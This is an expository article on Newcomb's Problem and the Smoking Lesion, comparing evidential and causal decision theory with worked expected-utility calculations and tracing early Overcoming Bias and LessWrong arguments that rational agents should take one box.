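# Newcomb-style decision problems and the rise of formal decision theories on LessWrong

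## Newcomb's Problem and the two rules it sets against each other

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In most everyday choices, its rules agree with one another and with common sense. Newcomb's Problem is a thought experiment in which two of these rules lead to opposite choices, and philosophers have argued over it since the 1960s without reaching a consensus. Writers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two websites about reasoning, later joined the debate and proposed their own decision theories, largely because they found both established rules unsatisfactory on this problem and a few similar ones.

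In Newcomb's problem, a being that is very good at forecasting people's choices, called the Predictor (Omega in most tellings on LessWrong), has put two boxes in front of you. The open box holds $1,000, which you can see. The closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. The Predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this, including the Predictor's excellent record, and nobody will touch the boxes before you choose.

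William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it three years later from a friend of Newcomb's and published the first paper on it in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the whole philosophical world was soon writing and arguing about it. In 1974, Martin Gardner's Scientific American column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's survey of readers' letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the other 17 thought the set-up impossible or contradictory. Nozick had earlier found his acquaintances split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly.

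### Expected utility, computed two ways

Both camps start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and here one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $3 on tails has an expected utility of ½ × 5 − ½ × 3 = 1, so it is better than not betting, which has an expected utility of 0.

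The coin lands the same way whether or not you bet, but in many decisions your choice affects the outcome. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. She overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on the case. Passing is worth 1 if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. Her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so she should study.

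So the probabilities have to vary with the act somehow. The two theories differ on how.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance, taken as evidence, goes with the best expected outcome. It weights each state of the world S by its probability *conditional on the act* A, written P(S | A), the probability the agent gives to S on the supposition that she does A:

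```
EDT value of A  =  sum over S of  P(S | A) × utility(A and S)
```

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would cause the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Its formula looks nearly the same, but the probabilities are unconditional:

```
CDT value of A  =  sum over K of  P(K) × utility(A and K)
```

The Ks in this version of the formula, which is David Lewis's from 1981, are what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't" is a dependency hypothesis, but "I will pass" is not, because studying affects whether it is true. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.7 to passing if she studies and failing if she doesn't, 0.2 to passing whatever she does, and 0.1 to failing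 whatever she does. The CDT formula then yields 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same values as EDT. The two theories agree when an act is evidence for a good outcome only because it helps to cause that outcome.

There are other ways of writing CDT. Robert Stalnaker's original proposal, in a 1972 letter to Lewis, used the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would happen", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares the main versions and finds that they differ mostly in how definite an answer they assume such "what would happen" questions have. All the versions give the same verdict in Newcomb's Problem.

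The payoffs are these:

| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *p* be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Under EDT, one-boxing makes it probable to degree *p* that the million is there, and two-boxing makes it probable only to degree 1 − *p*:

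```
one box:    1,000,000 × p
two boxes:  1,000,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000
```

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × *p* is more than 1,001,000. This happens when *p* is above 0.5005, so the Predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that even if the closed box held only ten times as much as the open one, any accuracy above 0.55 would favor taking one box.

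Under CDT the contents of the closed box are something the act cannot affect, so they carry a single probability, *q*, for both acts:

```
one box:    1,000,000 × q
two boxes:  1,000,000 × q + 1,000
```

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *q*, so an agent who follows CDT doesn't need to know how likely the million is. The comparison doesn't depend on *p* either.

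### The two arguments, premise by premise

The formulas are tidy statements of two arguments that people find compelling before they have seen any formula. The case for two boxes is the dominance argument:

1. The million is already in the closed box or it is not, and nothing you do now will change which.
2. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000.
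3. If it is not there, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing.
4. If one act does better than another in every possible state, and your choice has no causal influence on which state holds, you should do the better act.
5. So you should take both boxes.

The case for one box rests on the Predictor's track record:

1. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand.
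2. You have no evidence that sets you apart from those people in any way that matters to the prediction.
3. So if you take one box you will almost certainly get a million, and if you take both you will almost certainly get a thousand.
4. You should do the act on which you can expect to get the most.
5. So you should take one box.

Few people dispute premises 1 to 3 in either list, though a few of Gardner's correspondents tried to, one of them by comparing the closed box to an electron that has not yet "chosen" a slit. People mostly disagree about which list's fourth premise to accept.

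The student's bad argument for not studying was also a dominance argument, so the dominance principle needs some restriction. One could allow it only where the states are *probabilistically* independent of the acts. That would block the student's argument, but also the argument for two boxes, since the probability that the million is there depends on your choice. Nozick considered this repair in 1969 and rejected it. His example was a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines carriers toward scholarship. The son would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing it would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since who his father is was settled decades ago. The Smoking Lesion, a case with the same structure,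 later became the standard objection to EDT. On this view, dominance needs a causal restriction instead, as in premise 4 above, and the argument for two boxes then succeeds.

Nozick wrote that a clear case cannot by itself decide an unclear one, because whatever makes the unclear case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel must therefore explain why Newcomb's Problem feels different. He thought the same applied to one-boxers, particularly those who said the problem was really no different from one in which you choose first and the Predictor fills the boxes afterwards.

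Two-boxers argue that one-boxers' greater winnings don't show that one-boxing is the better choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that flying business class would make you rich. On this account, the wealthy one-boxers faced a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took the smaller sum, while the two-boxers had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. An economist made much the same argument in a 1974 letter to Gardner, saying that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups when the question is what one individual would get from each of two acts. One-boxers object that you can join whichever group you like, and on LessWrong this objection grew into a general argument that rational agents should win.

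The textbook also gives an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't use the word "dominance". Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or full. You know her advice in advance, so you may as well follow it even if no such friend exists.

An agent who follows EDT will pay a large sum to avoid free and relevant information, as an exercise in the textbook shows. Suppose the Predictor is 95% accurate and threatens to show you what is in the closed box unless you pay £100,000. If you saw the contents, you would take both boxes whatever they were, and people who take both can expect only £51,000. If you pay to stay ignorant and take one box, you can expect £850,000 after the fee. Two-boxers see this willingness to pay as a sign that something is badly wrong with EDT. A committed one-boxer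 can answer that £850,000 is still more than £51,000.

### Causal graphs, intervention and screening off

Later writers, especially the LessWrong theorists, represented this dispute with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, meaning anything that could turn out in more than one way, and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop. The graph comes with probabilities for each variable given its causes.

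Judea Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, mentions a case that needs only three nodes. Air pressure affects the reading on a barometer, and it also affects whether there is a storm:

```
barometer reading  <---  air pressure  --->  storm
```

Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, and the barometer shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time. If you *see* a low reading, the chance of a storm rises from 50% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If you see a high reading, it falls to 26%.

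Now suppose you push the needle to "high" with your finger. This is an intervention, meaning that you set a variable yourself instead of letting its causes determine it. Pearl writes it as do(reading = high). The arrow from pressure to reading disappears from the graph, and every other arrow stays. The chance of a storm is still 50%. Someone who confused observing a variable with setting it would tamper with barometers to prevent storms, or avoid the doctor to lower the probability of being ill.

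In the same graph, the pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm, which means that once you know the pressure, the reading adds no information about the storm. If the pressure is low, the chance of a storm is 80%, whatever the barometer shows. The reading and the storm are still correlated in the records, but only because they share a cause.

Newcomb's Problem takes four nodes. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, gives what he calls the obvious graph for it. Something about the agent, her disposition to choose one way or the other, is a common cause of her choice and of the prediction, and the choice and the prediction together fix the payoff:

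```
disposition  --->  choice      --->  payoff
disposition  --->  prediction  --->  payoff
```

There is no arrow from choice to prediction, but the two are correlated because the disposition influences both, just as the pressure influences both the reading and the storm. EDT treats your choice as an observation. Taking one box is then good evidence that you have a one-boxing disposition, and therefore that the predictor expected one box and you will get a million dollars. CDT treats your choice as an intervention, which deletes the arrow from disposition to choice. The probability of each prediction is then the same whatever you choose, so taking two boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

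Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced, because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern adds in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that an agent can use the same rule throughout, and it will give her CDT's advice if she represents herself as intervening and EDT's advice if she does not. The disagreement then becomes one about how she *should* represent herself. Schwarz argues that being free to choose does not imply being free to intervene, since "intervening" is a technical term and a genuine choice need not be an intervention in that sense. A choice that flows from the agent's character in the ordinary way still has an arrow coming into it in the causal graph, which an intervention would remove.

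If you could observe your own disposition directly, it would screen off your choice from the prediction. You would learn nothing more about the prediction from your choice, just as you learn nothing more from a barometer once you know the pressure. The two conditional probabilities in the EDT formula would be equal, so EDT, like CDT, would favour taking both boxes by $1,000. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent is always in roughly this position, because whatever causes her choice must work through beliefs and desires that she can inspect. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT. The defence is weakest in its claim about self-knowledge. Paul Horwich, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce a choice. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger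 (2023) defends a version in which the agent learns about her own attitudes as she deliberates, but he concedes that it does not reconcile the two theories in every case.

### Acts, policies and precommitments

So far we have evaluated the agent's act at the moment of choice, with the boxes in front of her. We could also evaluate two other things.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the standard problem she sees nothing that bears on the contents of the closed box, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two choices differ if both boxes are transparent. She then has four policies, since she can take one box or two if she sees the million and one box or two if she doesn't. Neal points out in a footnote that if her policy is to take one box when the million is missing and both when it is there, no prediction about her can come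 true. If her policy is to take both when the million is missing and one when it is there, either prediction comes true. He adds that advocates of EDT and of CDT widely agree on taking both boxes when they are transparent.

A precommitment binds you in advance to an act you might not choose when the time comes. Suppose you hear about the Predictor a week before it examines you, and you can make yourself into a person who will take one box, through a contract, a vow or long practice. What you do this week comes before the prediction and has a causal influence on what goes into the closed box, so CDT must count it. At 90% accuracy, binding yourself to one box is worth $900,000, and staying a person who will take both is worth $101,000. CDT now gives the same figures that EDT gave before.

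Both camps therefore accept precommitting before the Predictor makes its forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a causal decision theorist can accept this and still favor taking both boxes. On this view, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it later, and an agent who takes both boxes has chosen well even if she prepared badly. Several of Gardner's correspondents independently reached a similar position. They would try to commit to one box if the forecast was still to come, but would take both if the Predictor had made it before they first heard of the problem. In the first case, some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes anyway, though Nozick remarked that they gave the Predictor too little credit.

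People still disagree about what an agent should do if it did not or could not precommit and the Predictor has already filled the two boxes.

### What a genuine Newcomb problem requires

Some philosophers have doubted that anything could fit this description. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies the whole of what people take the paradox to specify. Neal, who favours two boxes in any version that could be staged with present technology, answers by listing what the specification is. His conditions, slightly compressed, are:

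- (a) The choosers are human beings.
- (b) They come from a population that includes people who end up on each side and people who are inclined to think carefully.
- (c) The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future.
- (d) It examines each chooser for a short while, without harming her or altering how she thinks.
- (e) It then makes its prediction and fills the boxes accordingly, and nobody can change the contents later.
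- (f) Only after that does the chooser sit down to deliberate, with ample time.
- (g) She may have thought about the question before, but she is free, in the ordinary sense of the word, to reconsider.
- (h) She takes one box or both and keeps the money.
- (i) The Predictor is right with the same probability about people who take one box and people who take two.
- (j) She believes, on strong evidence, that she knows the whole set-up, including the Predictor's accuracy.
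- (k) Given her choice, nothing else she knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct.
- (l) She cares only about the money, and every dollar counts the same.
- (m) Only this one round matters to her. She is not building a reputation for later rounds, and she does not care about other players or the Predictor's finances.

Most of these conditions are minor, but three are important. The two theories disagree only if condition (f) holds. If the chooser were still thinking when the Predictor examined her, her thoughts could causally influence the prediction, and CDT could favour one box for the reasons just given about precommitment. For the same reason, Neal dismisses a proposal to build a Predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. That leaves less than half a second between prediction and choice, which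 is not enough time to deliberate.

Condition (i) requires the Predictor to be accurate for each choice separately, not just overall. If 95% of people take both boxes, a Predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 95% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Taking one box would then be no evidence that the opaque box contains a million.

It is less clear how accurate the predictor has to be. The formulas conflict at any accuracy above 0.5005, but Nozick insisted on near certainty and supposed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take only one box even at 0.6.

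High accuracy does help with condition (k), which is the hardest to meet. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, you might believe that you belong to an unusual tenth of humanity whom it cannot read, but that is harder to believe at 99.99%. Neal shows how easily the condition fails with a story that three one-boxing philosophers published in 2019 to make fun of two-boxers. A philosophy graduate student takes both boxes on a game show and wins only $1,000. The show's oracle has asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. From that question and her classmates' scorn for one-boxing, she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides anything, so anyone would agree that she should take both.

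Neal repairs the story by making her a newcomer to philosophy who has just left a career in military intelligence and has never heard what her classmates think about the problem. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice can give her evidence about the others, and so about the box. But if she thinks her years in intelligence set her apart from them, it gives her no such evidence, and the conflict between the two theories disappears again.

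## The Smoking Lesion as an objection to evidential decision theory

Newcomb's Problem is an awkward test of EDT because people disagree about the right answer and the Predictor is hypothetical. From the late 1970s, causal decision theorists therefore looked for cases with the same structure in which almost everyone would agree on what to do, and found them mainly in medicine. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a medical Newcomb problem, a disease and a behaviour tend to occur together because they share a cause, although neither causes the other. Nozick's story about the scholar's son and the hereditary disease was an early example.

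Smoking soon became the favourite example. Stalnaker's 1972 letter, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*, already describes a man deciding whether to smoke. He thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that the genes that cause cancer also tend to produce a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker wrote that an act can be evidence for a good outcome without contributing to it, but that "only an ostrich" would see that evidence as a reason to do the act.

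Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed Stalnaker's proposal. They called the evidential quantity an act's *value*, which measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and reserved *utility* for the causal quantity. They held that a rational person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she did each act. Lewis accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent cannot control. A 1983 dissertation from the University of Illinois at Chicago, *Rational Decision Theory*, listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's Problem as a well-known counterexample. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in the 1950s that genes might explain why smokers get cancer, and Stern calls his own version of the case "Big Tobacco's Dream".

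### The case in numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the standard form of the story to Brian Skyrms's work of 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion, which is a patch of damaged tissue, gives people a liking for smoking and separately gives them cancer:

```
smoking  <---  lesion  --->  cancer
```

The agent knows all this but cannot check whether she has the lesion. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Should she smoke?

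Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% smoke and 99% get cancer. Of those who don't, 30% smoke and 1% get cancer. Smoking has a value of 1,000 and cancer has a value of −1,000,000.

In this population 42% of people smoke: 18% are smokers with the lesion and 24% are smokers without it. A smoker therefore has the lesion with probability 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. For a non-smoker, the probability is 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03. These figures give a probability of cancer of 0.43 for people who smoke and about 0.044 for people who abstain. A simple application of EDT puts them straight into the formula:

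```
smoke:     1,000 − 0.43 × 1,000,000    =  −429,000
abstain:       0 − 0.0438 × 1,000,000  =   −43,800
```

Abstaining comes out far ahead. On these figures, EDT would tell her to smoke only if she valued it at more than about 386,000.

Skyrms's version of CDT separates the factors that the agent may influence from those she may not. It works out the expected utility of each act with the lesion and without it, then averages the two results using the plain probability of the lesion:

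```
smoke:     0.2 × (1,000 − 990,000) + 0.8 × (1,000 − 10,000)  =  −205,000
abstain:   0.2 × (0 − 990,000)     + 0.8 × (0 − 10,000)      =  −206,000
```

CDT favors smoking by 1,000, the value of the pleasure of smoking. Most people side with CDT here because an agent who abstains for EDT's reason gives up something she enjoys without protecting herself from cancer. If a tyrant forced half of the people with the lesion to smoke and the other half to abstain, 99% of each half would get cancer.

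CDT's advice depends on her being almost certain that smoking is harmless. Stalnaker's man assigns a probability of one half to the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. If that hypothesis, when true, accounted for the whole gap between 4.4% and 43%, smoking would raise his chance of cancer by about 19 percentage points on average, and CDT too would recommend that he abstain. With these payoffs, a probability of only 0.26% for the causal hypothesis is enough to reverse CDT's advice. Readers know that smoking really does cause cancer, so those who feel uneasy about the advice to smoke may just not believe the story's premise that it doesn't.

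### Solomon, chewing gum and toxoplasmosis

Other versions of the case avoid this distraction because they don't require readers to set aside what they know about medicine. The LessWrong post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* restates Gibbard and Harper's example, in which King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. Uncharismatic leaders often have such affairs and often lose their thrones to revolts, while charismatic leaders seldom do either. The affair would not cause a revolt, since a lack of charisma separately explains the affairs and the revolts. Solomon cares more about his throne than about the woman, so EDT seems to tell him to abstain.

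Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replaced smoking with chewing gum in a 2010 paper on timeless decision theory. A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it reports these death rates:

| | Has the gene | Does not have the gene |
| --- | --- | --- |
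| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

The two studies cannot both be exactly right about the same population, since no mixture of 89% and 8% makes 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument. Gum protects people in both columns, so Yudkowsky calls chewing the dominant action in a passage of his paper quoted in the LessWrong post *chocolate ice cream after all*. An agent who avoids gum to escape the bad news makes her own death more likely, whereas in the smoking story she only misses a pleasure. Few readers have strong feelings about gum, and the story doesn't need to say that the agent likes it.

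Later writers on LessWrong used toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats carry, instead of the smoking lesion. In their version, the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent is deciding whether to stroke a kitten that she knows is not infected. They preferred this version because readers don't have to imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

### From smoking to two boxes

Causal decision theorists wanted more from the case than an embarrassment for EDT. They also wanted an argument for taking both boxes. Gibbard and Harper noticed, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, that one can turn a model of Newcomb's Problem into a model of the Smoking Lesion just by renaming its parts:

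| Newcomb's Problem | Smoking Lesion |
| --- | --- |
| Disposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Empty box | Death |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking one box | Abstaining |

In both Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion, something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the large prize, and she then chooses whether to take a small sure gain. EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 for the same reason it recommends not smoking. If that reason is bad in one case, it should be bad in the other. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent either smokes and takes both boxes, or abstains and takes one.

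The argument is strong against anyone whose only reason for taking one box is the conditional probability, but weaker against someone with another reason, because the renaming covers only the probabilities and the causal arrows. The analogy can also be used to argue against smoking. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, *The Smoking Lesion*, one reader accepted that you shouldn't smoke, because abstaining improves your chances in the same sense that taking one box does. Another replied that the right choice was far more obvious in the smoking case, so a true parallel would make him more confident in taking both boxes. But he doubted the parallel, because the Predictor detects and responds to the disposition to take both boxes, while the disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and only shares a cause with the disease.

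Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from the Smoking Lesion with a test that assumes no new theory. An agent who follows CDT is offered two binding precommitments. One makes her take a single box and takes effect before the Predictor makes its forecast. The other makes her abstain from smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first, because it causes the million to be there, and refuse the second, because she would lose 1,000 with no benefit to her health. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards. A two-boxer can reply that only the earlier opportunities differ and the later choices are still equivalent.

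### The tickle defence

Evidentialists had a more direct reply in the tickle defence, on which EDT never recommended abstaining in the first place. The calculation above used the frequencies for the whole population, but if the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge (the "tickle"), the agent can notice whether she has it. In the causal graph the urge lies between the lesion and the act:

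```
smoking  <---  urge  <---  lesion  --->  cancer
```

To illustrate the reply, suppose that 95% of people with the lesion have the urge and 20% of the others do, and that 94% of those with the urge smoke and 14% of those without it do. These figures reproduce the earlier smoking rates of 90% and 30%. An agent who notices the urge should raise her estimate of her chance of cancer from 20.6% to about 54%. She has this bad news before she chooses, and among people with the urge the chance of cancer is 54% whether or not they smoke. EDT therefore values smoking at −541,000 and abstaining at −542,000, and recommends smoking. If she notices no urge, her chance of cancer is about 2.5% either way, and smoking again wins by 1,000 if it is still worth that much to her.

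The gum case works the same way. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection can hardly have given carriers of the gene a tendency to act on a new study. The gene therefore presumably works by making them like gum. If someone who has never liked gum starts chewing it after reading the table, that isn't evidence that they carry the gene.

In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells argues that EDT agrees with CDT in general, not just in the medical cases, so under his defence EDT no longer supports taking one box.

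Richard Jeffrey, who had set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision*, tried a related repair in the book's second edition. He required a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning roughly that it must still look best once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. In the smoking case, the decision itself is evidence about cancer, and carrying it out adds no further evidence. If the agent supposes that she has decided to smoke, she puts her chance of cancer at 43% whether or not she then smokes, and if she supposes that she has decided to abstain, she puts it at 4.4% either way. Smoking is better by 1,000 in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice. This repair also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

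Causal decision theorists can accept these calculations and still object to how evidentialists justify the probabilities in them. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes naive EDT, which uses the raw frequencies, from sophisticated EDT, which in effect holds fixed whatever confounds the link between act and outcome. On Vassend's view, sophisticated EDT covertly imitates causal reasoning. He argues that if evidentialists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between EDT and causal decision theory disappears. An evidentialist could reply that the agent must consider her urge because it is part of her evidence, whether or not she has heard of confounders.

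### How well the agent must know herself

The defence assumes that the lesion causes smoking only by causing a desire to smoke, and that the agent knows whether she has this desire. Stalnaker had already excluded the second assumption, since his smoker "has no independent way" to find out whether he has the nervous temperament in question.

Bas van Fraassen attacked the first assumption with a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Smoking is then evidence of the gene even given the agent's desire and decision, so the case threatens ratifiability too. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), answers that such an agent can only choose whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees in his review of Ahmed's treatment, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*.

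The assumption about self-knowledge is a bigger problem, partly because it has to hold almost perfectly. Suppose that in the population above, the agent is right 90% of the time about whether she has the urge, while her behaviour follows the urge she really has. If she seems to feel the urge, her chance of cancer is about 53% if she smokes and 16% if she abstains, so EDT still recommends abstaining. Her error rate would have to fall to about one in 14,000 before EDT would recommend smoking. That figure depends on invented numbers, but when cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, even a small remaining correlation between smoking and cancer outweighs the pleasure.

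Eells objected in 1984 that, when written out in full, the problem seems contrived because it requires people to choose while uncertain about their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that in a population of agents who all follow simple EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's statistics must therefore come from people who choose differently from her, and she must not realise this.

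Schwarz doesn't find ignorance of one's own desires contrived, and notes that, according to many popular psychological theories, people often act on desires they are unaware of. Ahmed, following Horwich, suggests that an agent who lacked full information about her beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz replies that decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires. She can do this reliably even if she can't report what they are, just as people can speak grammatically even if they can't state the rules of grammar.

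### Ahmed on medical cases

Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for medical cases but not Eells's conclusion that EDT always agrees with CDT. The only realistic problems in which he accepts that the two theories disagree are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people in separate rooms each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they think alike, one's choice can be evidence about the other's even after she has taken full account of her own desires, because they may also reason in the same way. EDT then recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, and neither answer is plainly wrong. On Ahmed's account, EDT can recommend both smoking and taking one box, a combination that Gibbard and Harper's argument had ruled out.

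The same point limits Ahmed's treatment of the lesion. If a lesion shaped how people deliberate, for instance by drawing them over the years towards one decision theory, there would be a correlation that remained even after they noticed an urge. Ahmed would regard such a disease as unrealistic, since the cause of ordinary addiction affects what people want.

He also has two ways of managing with less self-knowledge. The first is that deliberation supplies the missing information, since an agent who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will and can infer the desire. Schwarz objects that this comes too late. If she is already certain that she will smoke, the probabilities conditional on her abstaining are undefined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

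Ahmed's other argument is a reduction to absurdity. Suppose EDT requires the agent to abstain, and she knows both that smoking would be worse news and that she would abstain only for that reason. If she then abstains, she learns only that she is the kind of person who follows EDT. That is no evidence about her genes, so smoking would not be worse news, contrary to the assumption.

Schwarz's "Smoking Lesion 2" is designed to avoid Ahmed's argument. The agent believes that everyone with the gene smokes, because it gives them a desire so strong that they prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. She is one of them, with a slight preference for smoking and a strong preference for avoiding cancer, but she doesn't know it. If she abstains, she can be confident that she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining, while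 CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's argument fails because she doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news by her own standards. If she had the gene, she would want to smoke even if she also got cancer.

Schwarz is not fully convinced that this story is coherent. If it is, he thinks it is a problem for EDT no matter how rare such people are, though Ahmed might dismiss it as unrealistic. The verdict is also less obvious than in the short version of the case. One reader in the 2010 discussion asked whether people would still smoke if every smoker so far had turned out to have the lesion and no abstainer had. Some others replied that there would then be no decision left to make.

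## The argument that rational agents should win

Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's Problem for more than thirty years before bloggers took it up. One early post was computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). Aaronson wanted to take one box without believing that the future affects the past.

Aaronson argues that the Predictor must be able to foresee anything about the chooser, because her decision could depend on anything in her mind. He imagines a chooser who remembers summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. He concludes that the Predictor must be running a simulation detailed enough to count as a second copy of her. The copy has all the same thoughts, so the chooser can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the copy, she chooses before the Predictor fills the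 boxes, and her choice helps determine what goes into them.

On this account even CDT favors taking one box. Suppose she assigns probability *s* to being the copy, and in either case cares only about what the real chooser earns. Taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 if she is the copy and costs $1,000 if she is real, so taking one box is better whenever *s* is above 1/1001.

A reader, Wolfgang, objected that the Predictor has to forecast only one decision, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the chooser could make it depend on any part she liked, though another reader doubted that people have that much control. Wolfgang then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor would only have to check whether each person knew and accepted it. That seems right, and it means the argument covers only Predictors that work by simulation,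 while the original puzzle doesn't say how the Predictor works.

The economist Robin Hanson, who later ran Overcoming Bias, saw the puzzle as ordinary time-inconsistency, because the best plan just before the Predictor gets its last data is no longer the best act once you face the boxes. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because those two moments are supposed to be identical. They are identical if the chooser may be the Predictor's simulation, but not in the standard version, where the Predictor has finished before the chooser begins to deliberate.

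### Yudkowsky's case for one box

Yudkowsky published *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on Overcoming Bias on 31 January 2008. He wrote that he had worked out a formal theory that takes one box (later published as timeless decision theory), but that explaining it would take a small book, which he had shelved. The post instead gives his reasons for wanting such a theory, which he conceded were not a conclusive criticism of CDT. Above all, he insisted that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever the agent values, which may include other people's happiness.

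His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The Predictor pays according to the choice it expects, whatever reasoning leads to that choice.
2. You can reason in any way you like, so nothing stops you from being someone who makes the choice it pays for.
3. A rational agent never envies another agent's mere choice.
4. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 envies the one-boxer's choice.
5. So the rule that told her to take both boxes is defective, and she should replace it.

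The opening premise is a reply to the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrational people. The Predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whether they follow EDT or a superstition. Yudkowsky grants that the complaint would be fair about some other imaginable beings, such as one that rewarded only people born with a certain gene, or only people whose brains list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order.

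Causal decision theorists object that one-boxing makes sense only if you believe your choice affects what is in the box. Yudkowsky replied that he could simply take the one box without believing this. His reply shows that one-boxing is possible without that belief, but the reason to do it has to come from the premises about envy.

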